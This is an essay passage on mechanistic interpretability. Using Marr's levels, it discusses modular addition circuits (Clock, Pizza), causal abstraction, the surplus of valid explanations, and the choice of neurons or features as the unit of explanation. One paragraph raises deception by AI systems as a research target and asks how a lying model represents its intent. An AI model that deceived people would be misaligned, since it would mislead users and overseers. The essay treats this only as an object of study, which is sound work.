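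Nanda and colleagues' network used five circles, with frequencies k = 14, 35, 41, 42 and 52. When they removed these five frequencies from the network's activity, its accuracy fell to chance. When they removed all the other frequencies, the network did slightly better than before. They also replaced the network's final scores with a weighted sum of five cosines, one for each circle, which lowered the loss on unseen pairs from 2.4 × 10⁻⁷ to 4.7 × 10⁻⁸. These results are unusually strong evidence for a claim about an algorithm.

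### Averaging points

Step 2 of the Clock multiplies quantities that depend on a by quantities that depend on b. A transformer can do this with its attention mechanism, which controls how much each symbol's information contributes to the result. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained two networks to add modulo 59. One was an ordinary transformer, and the other was the same except that its attention was constant, which removed the easy way to multiply. The constant-attention network still learned to add, using an algorithm that nobody had described before.

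This algorithm, the Pizza, also starts by placing the numbers on a circle, but it then takes the midpoint between a and b. On the 12-hour clock, 2 and 3 are at 60 and 90 degrees, and their midpoint is at 75 degrees. Doubling that angle gives 150 degrees, or 5 o'clock. The numbers 8 and 9 also add up to 5 on a clock, and their midpoint is at 255 degrees, directly opposite the first midpoint. The midpoints of all pairs with the same sum lie on one line through the centre, and these lines divide the circle like the cuts in a pizza.

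A network can double the angle using only absolute values, which are easy for its units to compute:

|cos wa + cos wb| − |sin wa + sin wb| ≈ 2 · |cos(w(a − b)/2)| · cos(w(a + b))

A similar combination gives the sine. The result points in the right direction, but its length depends on the midpoint's distance from the centre, which is |cos(π(a − b)/12)| on the 12-hour clock.

| Sum | Clock | Pizza | Length of Pizza's signal |
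|---|---|---|---|
| 2 + 3 | 60° + 90° = 150°, so 5 | 2 × 75° = 150°, so 5 | 0.97 |
| 10 + 3 | 300° + 90° = 390° = 30°, so 1 | 2 × 15° = 30°, so 1 | 0.26 |
| 1 + 7 | 30° + 210° = 240°, so 8 | Midpoint at the centre, so no answer | 0 |

On a clock face, 1 is opposite 7 and 2 is opposite 8, so Pizza can't distinguish 1 + 7 from 2 + 8. Modulo 59, no two numbers are exactly opposite, but some nearly are. Zhong and colleagues' network compensated by using several circles, including ones with k = 17, 3 and 44. Two numbers that differ by 26 are almost opposite on the k = 17 circle, where the signal has a length of only 0.03. Its length is 0.53 on the k = 3 circle and 0.34 on the k = 44 circle. The network got 33 percent of sums right with one circle and 91 percent with three.

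The two networks give the same answers, so Zhong and colleagues needed other ways to tell the algorithms apart. Pizza's score for the correct answer depends on a − b, while the Clock's does not. The scores in the network with constant attention showed this dependence. For each circle separately, Pizza's formula explained 99 percent of the variation in scores, compared with about 75 percent for the Clock's. Zhong and colleagues then varied the strength of attention between the two extremes and saw sharp switches from one algorithm to the other. Some networks ran several imperfect versions of Pizza in parallel, and some used neither algorithm.

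Whether the hardware could easily multiply was a good guide to which algorithm to expect, but no one could have predicted the algorithm from the task. Knowing the task did help researchers test the candidates, because it let them calculate what each algorithm should do with every pair of numbers.

### A shared method

In *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks*, Gavin McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock and Pizza are two ways of carrying out one method. The method resembles the Chinese Remainder Theorem, which splits a sum into smaller sums. Since 12 = 3 × 4, one can add 1 and 7 modulo 12 by finding the total's remainders when divided by 3 and by 4. Dividing by 3 leaves 2, so the answer must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. Dividing by 4 leaves 0, so the answer must also be 0, 4 or 8, and only 8 is in both lists.

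McCracken and colleagues first guessed that networks would learn this theorem whenever n can be split into suitable factors. Early results supported this, since the networks preferred frequencies that divide n exactly. But a network often learned only one such frequency alongside several that don't divide n, and its neurons behaved much the same for both kinds. The theorem also can't split 59 or 113, which are prime.

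They therefore proposed an approximate version, in which each circle narrows the answer to a group of neighbouring numbers. In Zhong and colleagues' network, for example, neighbouring numbers on the circle with k = 17 differ by 7, so the neurons that respond to 8 also respond to 1 and 15. The neighbours of 8 are 28 and 47 on the circle with k = 3, and 4 and 12 on the circle with k = 44. If the correct answer is 8, these three circles narrow it to three groups that have only 8 in common.

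The theory predicts that the number of circles a network needs grows only with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues found this pattern in Clock networks, Pizza networks and simpler networks without attention. In the simpler networks, they could also replace the neurons with pure waves without losing accuracy. Nobody knows why a network with a single hidden layer and fixed input codes learns about n/2 frequencies, while one with an extra layer or trainable codes learns only a few.

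The unification is partly a matter of definition. According to the paper's appendix, any neuron whose activity follows a wave counts as responding to a group of neighbouring numbers, so the claim would still hold under many different findings about how the neurons work together. The shared description also omits that only the Pizza algorithm has trouble with numbers on opposite sides of the circle, which matters for predicting errors.

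In the appendix, McCracken and colleagues place the shared method at Marr's computational level, though only as a "retrospective lens". The method is still an algorithm, because a table of all 3,481 sums modulo 59 would compute the same function without any circles. But it is less specific than the Clock or Pizza, since it specifies what each group of neurons contributes to the answer but not how they compute it. In that respect it is rather like Peacocke's level 1.5.

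The case shows that the boundary between "what" and "how" can depend on what is being compared. Someone comparing the Clock with Pizza will see their shared method, placing numbers on a circle, as what both do, while someone comparing that method with a table of sums will see it as one way to add. Marr's "why" is a firmer guide to the computational level, because the reason 8 is the right answer to 1 + 7 does not depend on placing numbers on a circle.

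### The right way to look at multiplication

Networks also grok multiplication modulo a prime, but until recently their method looked much messier. Researchers analysed these networks with the same Fourier transform that revealed the Clock and found activity at nearly every frequency. *The Discrete-Log Clock* (2026) attributes this spread to the choice of transform.

The explanation depends on a fact about multiplication. Modulo 7, every number from 1 to 6 is a power of 3:

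| Power of 3 | 3⁰ | 3¹ | 3² | 3³ | 3⁴ | 3⁵ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Remainder after division by 7 | 1 | 3 | 2 | 6 | 4 | 5 |

Numbers can be multiplied modulo 7 by writing each as a power of 3 and adding the exponents. For example, 6 is equivalent to 3³ and 4 to 3⁴, so their product is equivalent to 3⁷. The exponents repeat after six steps, so this is the same as 3¹, or 3, which is the remainder when 24 is divided by 7. Mathematicians call these exponents discrete logarithms, and the network multiplies by adding them around a circle. When the analysis puts the numbers in order of their exponents, only a few frequencies remain and the neurons sort neatly by frequency.

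This is a good example of Marr's argument that data about circuits make sense only to someone who understands the task. Everyone who studied these networks knew that they multiplied, but the analysis succeeded only once it used the mathematical fact that makes multiplication as easy as addition. Few tasks have such a complete theory, however, and theory has limits even for addition, where Zhong and colleagues found the Pizza algorithm by noticing that a network's scores did not fit the Clock algorithm.

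### Matching interventions

A researcher who proposes an algorithm needs a general way to test whether a network runs it. One answer is causal abstraction, a relation in which interventions on the algorithm and matching interventions on the network have matching effects. Geiger, Harding and Icard (2025), in *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation*, write the condition as

τ(Run(Lᵢ)) = Run(H_ω(i))

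Here L is the network, H is the algorithm, and i is an intervention on the network. The function ω maps i to the matching intervention on the algorithm, Run gives the result of running the network or the algorithm under its intervention, and τ translates the network's activity into values of the algorithm's variables. The equation must hold for every intervention in the chosen set.

Geiger and colleagues' example is a puzzle that psychologists give to children and chimpanzees. The subject sees two pairs of objects and must say whether the two pairs have the same relation. For two diamonds and two smiling faces, the answer is yes because the objects in each pair match. The answer is also yes for a diamond with a square and a smiling face with a frowning one, because neither pair matches. An obvious algorithm checks whether each pair matches, then compares the two results.

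Suppose we give a network two diamonds and two unlike faces. The correct answer is no, because only one pair matches. We then run the network with a diamond and a square as the first pair, record the activity that supposedly represents whether that pair matches, and copy it into the earlier run. Making the same change in the algorithm switches the first pair from "match" to "no match". Neither pair now matches, so the algorithm's answer becomes yes. If the network's answer also becomes yes, the algorithm has passed one test. Researchers call this swap an interchange intervention, and they score an algorithm by the share of swaps after which it and the network agree. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) uses this score to test algorithms on Alpaca, a language model.

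Geiger and others trained a network on the puzzle but could not find any set of neurons that held the answer for one pair. The algorithm fitted only after they rotated the layer's activity so that each new coordinate combined several neurons. *Causal Abstraction* (2023), which sets out the formal theory, allows for variables spread across neurons in this way.

The Lampinen study of representation biases showed that the strongest signals in a network can be misleading. Swapping the network's internal activations between inputs therefore gives better evidence of its algorithm than a correlation does, because a swap tests whether the network uses a signal at all. But more than one algorithm may pass the same swap tests.

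### Too many explanations

In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) checked whether the usual criteria single out one explanation. They trained a network with two hidden layers of three neurons each to compute XOR, which is 1 only when its two inputs differ. The network was small enough for them to try every possible circuit.

One can compute XOR in several ways. For inputs a and b, two of them are

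(a OR b) AND NOT (a AND b)

(a AND NOT b) OR (b AND NOT a)

The two formulas always give the same answer but use different intermediate steps. When both inputs are 1, both brackets in the first formula are 1 and both in the second are 0. An explanation of the network should therefore identify which formula the network uses, if either, and where.

Méloux and colleagues searched in two directions. In the circuit-first search, they looked for parts of the network that could compute XOR on their own, then tried to interpret each neuron as a logic gate. They found 85 such circuits, which had about 536 consistent interpretations each on average. In the algorithm-first search, they took two candidate algorithms and looked for places in the network where each would pass every interchange intervention. They found 159 such places, including at least one for each algorithm.

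As the networks' hidden layers grew from two neurons to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to 910,000 in the circuit-first search and from 8 to 3,700 in the algorithm-first search. Fewer than 2 percent of the networks had exactly one valid location for an algorithm, and none had exactly one interpreted circuit. Networks trained to compute several logic gates at once had fewer explanations, probably because they had less spare capacity, but the number stopped falling at about four gates. Méloux and colleagues also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and its last few layers alone contained 3,209 valid circuits.

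The raw counts exaggerate the problem. A network with six hidden neurons can't contain 85 separate circuits, so many of them must overlap. XOR also has only four possible inputs, which gives an experimenter few chances to rule out a wrong algorithm, whereas a proposed algorithm for addition modulo 113 can be tested on thousands of pairs. But two different algorithms passed every test, regardless of how the circuits are counted, and Méloux and colleagues are right that anyone who expects the problem to disappear in larger networks should explain why.

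This is a bigger problem for Marr than the usual complaint about neural data. The experimenters knew the function exactly, had complete data on the network and could intervene anywhere. So they had what they needed at the computational and implementational levels, and the criteria still did not determine the algorithm. Starting with an algorithm left fewer explanations than starting with a circuit, but usually more than one.

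### When the mapping does the work

Recovering a network's algorithm is hard partly because it requires a translation between the network's activity and the algorithm's variables. Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that if this translation can be arbitrarily complicated, then under fairly mild conditions any algorithm for a task will fit any network.

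The logical function a neuron represents can depend on how a researcher labels its activity. Suppose the activity is 2a + b, where a and b are each 0 or 1. The four possible inputs then produce four different values, 0, 1, 2 and 3. If the researcher labels 3 as "true" and the other values as "false", the neuron represents a AND b. Labelling only 1 and 2 as "true" makes it represent XOR instead. The activity only identifies the input, so the choice of labels determines which of the 16 logical functions of two inputs the neuron represents.

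Sutter and colleagues showed that this happens in practice, using a task in which a language model reads a sentence such as "After Ann and Tom arrived, Tom gave the keys to" and has to continue with "Ann". With a powerful enough mapping, an algorithm for this task scored 100 percent on interchange interventions in untrained language models with random weights. As training went on, simpler mappings were enough for a perfect score. This suggests that the complexity of the mapping is itself evidence, and that researchers should compare each trained network with an untrained one.

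The most common remedy is to allow only linear mappings, such as rotations. This blocks the proof, but it assumes that networks store information linearly, which they don't always do. Geiger and colleagues mention small recurrent networks that learned to repeat a sequence of symbols. These networks used the direction of a signal to store each symbol's identity and the size of the signal to store the symbol's place in the sequence. A linear mapping would miss this encoding.

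Geiger and colleagues prefer to accept the proof and ask more of an explanation. A network may implement an algorithm in a minimal sense without the algorithm explaining its behaviour well. A good explanation should also predict behaviour on new inputs. A child who solves the puzzle about pairs by comparing two relations should also solve it when arrows replace the faces, provided she can tell up from down. Geiger and colleagues cite a study of language models that had to judge whether a price lay between two limits. Finding the right variables inside the model helped predict whether it would succeed when the price was in Canadian dollars or Turkish lira.

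Testing the mapping on new inputs is the better remedy, because there is no reason to expect a mapping that only labels familiar inputs to work on unfamiliar ones. It also raises the question of what the task is again, since someone has to decide which new inputs count as the same problem.

Méloux and colleagues suggest that researchers might also give up on finding a single explanation and accept any that lets them predict and control the network. That seems reasonable for an engineer who wants to fix one fault, but it isn't enough for someone who needs to know how a network will behave in untested conditions, because two algorithms that agree on every test so far may disagree on the next input.

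### Which level a claim is about

*Multilevel Interpretability of Artificial Neural Networks* (He, Achterberg and colleagues, 2024) recommends that every study state the level of its main claim. For a model that makes verbs agree with their subjects, "It writes grammatical sentences" is a claim at the computational level. "It finds the subject, checks whether it is singular or plural, and chooses the verb to match" is at the algorithmic level, and "these neurons signal a plural subject" is at the implementational level. Evidence for one of these claims may have no bearing on the others.

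The advice is useful, though the example at the computational level includes only the "what" and omits the "why". The omission matters more in the other case He and colleagues discuss, deception by AI systems. They ask what counts as lying, what the behaviour achieves for the system, how the system represents the truth and the intention to mislead, and which parts of the network do so. They find that most research has dealt with the last question and that the computational level remains "relatively underexplored". Researchers who skip the definition may find a circuit that is active whenever the model says something false, including when it makes an ordinary mistake.

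Martina Vilas and colleagues made a similar proposal in 2024. According to He and colleagues, Vilas and colleagues emphasise that findings at each level limit the possibilities at the others. For example, Zhong and colleagues' networks with constant attention can't easily multiply, so they are unlikely to use the Clock. Vilas and colleagues also want each explanation to be tested in several independent ways, which Méloux and colleagues see as one way to deal with the surplus of explanations they found.

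Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, offer more specific rules, several drawn from mistakes in neuroscience. Information that an experimenter can read from a network may play no part in its behaviour. For example, language models carry grammatical information that they don't need for the task they were trained on. Ablation can show that a component matters without showing what it does. When experimenters briefly silence one brain region in a zebra finch, the bird stops singing properly, but after permanent damage to the same region its song recovers. The sudden silencing apparently disturbs other circuits that depend on the region. In language models, later components can partly compensate for an ablated one, so ablation may also understate a component's importance.

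Researchers who know what the parts do must still work out how the parts depend on each other. Hu and colleagues describe an experiment on mice that had to remember a movement briefly before making it. When the experimenters silenced the relevant area in one half of the brain, its activity quickly returned to the right pattern, but when they silenced it in both halves, the activity did not recover. Each half could therefore hold the plan and restore it in the other, which silencing only one half would not have shown.

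The rule that departs most from common practice is to treat the unit of explanation as a hypothesis. Researchers usually decide at the start to study neurons, circuits or patterns across a whole layer, then report an explanation in those terms. Hu et al. want them to revisit that choice once they have results. This happened, unplanned, in the research on modular addition. Nanda et al. and Zhong et al. described what happens on each circle and concluded that networks use different algorithms. McCracken et al. looked at how all the circles combine and found an algorithm that the networks share.

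### Neurons again

The most disputed unit is the single neuron, as it was in Barlow's day. Early studies of image-recognition networks found neurons that responded to recognisable objects. But many others seemed to respond to several unrelated things, and the usual explanation was that a network has to represent more concepts than it has neurons. Researchers turned to sparse autoencoders, extra networks trained to describe a layer's activity as a sum of a few "features" from a much longer list. Barez, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding AI from the Inside*, date the first use of this method on models with billions of parameters to 2024. The features are often easier to interpret than neurons, but Hu and colleagues note that two autoencoders trained separately on the same activity can produce different features.

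Hu and colleagues cite evidence for and against using the single neuron as the unit of explanation. In the prefrontal cortex, researchers could still read the details of a task from the combined activity of many neurons after excluding those that were individually selective. In artificial networks, a unit's selectivity is sometimes a poor guide to how much it matters for the task. But in 2020 Bau and colleagues found units that responded to recognisable things, and changing the activity of these units changed what the network did. The single neuron may therefore be the right unit for only some explanations.

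Neurons were a good unit of analysis for the addition network, where Nanda and colleagues found that most neurons handled a single frequency. This fits Whittington and Dorrell's argument that limited resources can favour neurons with one job each, as in their two-neuron example. But knowing each neuron's job is not enough to identify the algorithm. Someone who knew only that a certain neuron handles the frequency k = 42 would still have to discover that the network adds angles.

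Whether a neuron appears to have one job also depends on how the researcher describes the possible jobs. In the multiplication network, the neurons seemed to respond to a mix of frequencies until researchers ordered the numbers by their exponents, and then each neuron had a clear role. Sometimes no special theory is necessary. Barez and colleagues recall that in 2015 and 2016 researchers inspected the neurons of text-predicting networks by hand and found some that tracked quotation marks, brackets or the length of a line. Nobody had worked out beforehand that a network would need such neurons, but researchers could recognize their roles from ordinary knowledge of text.
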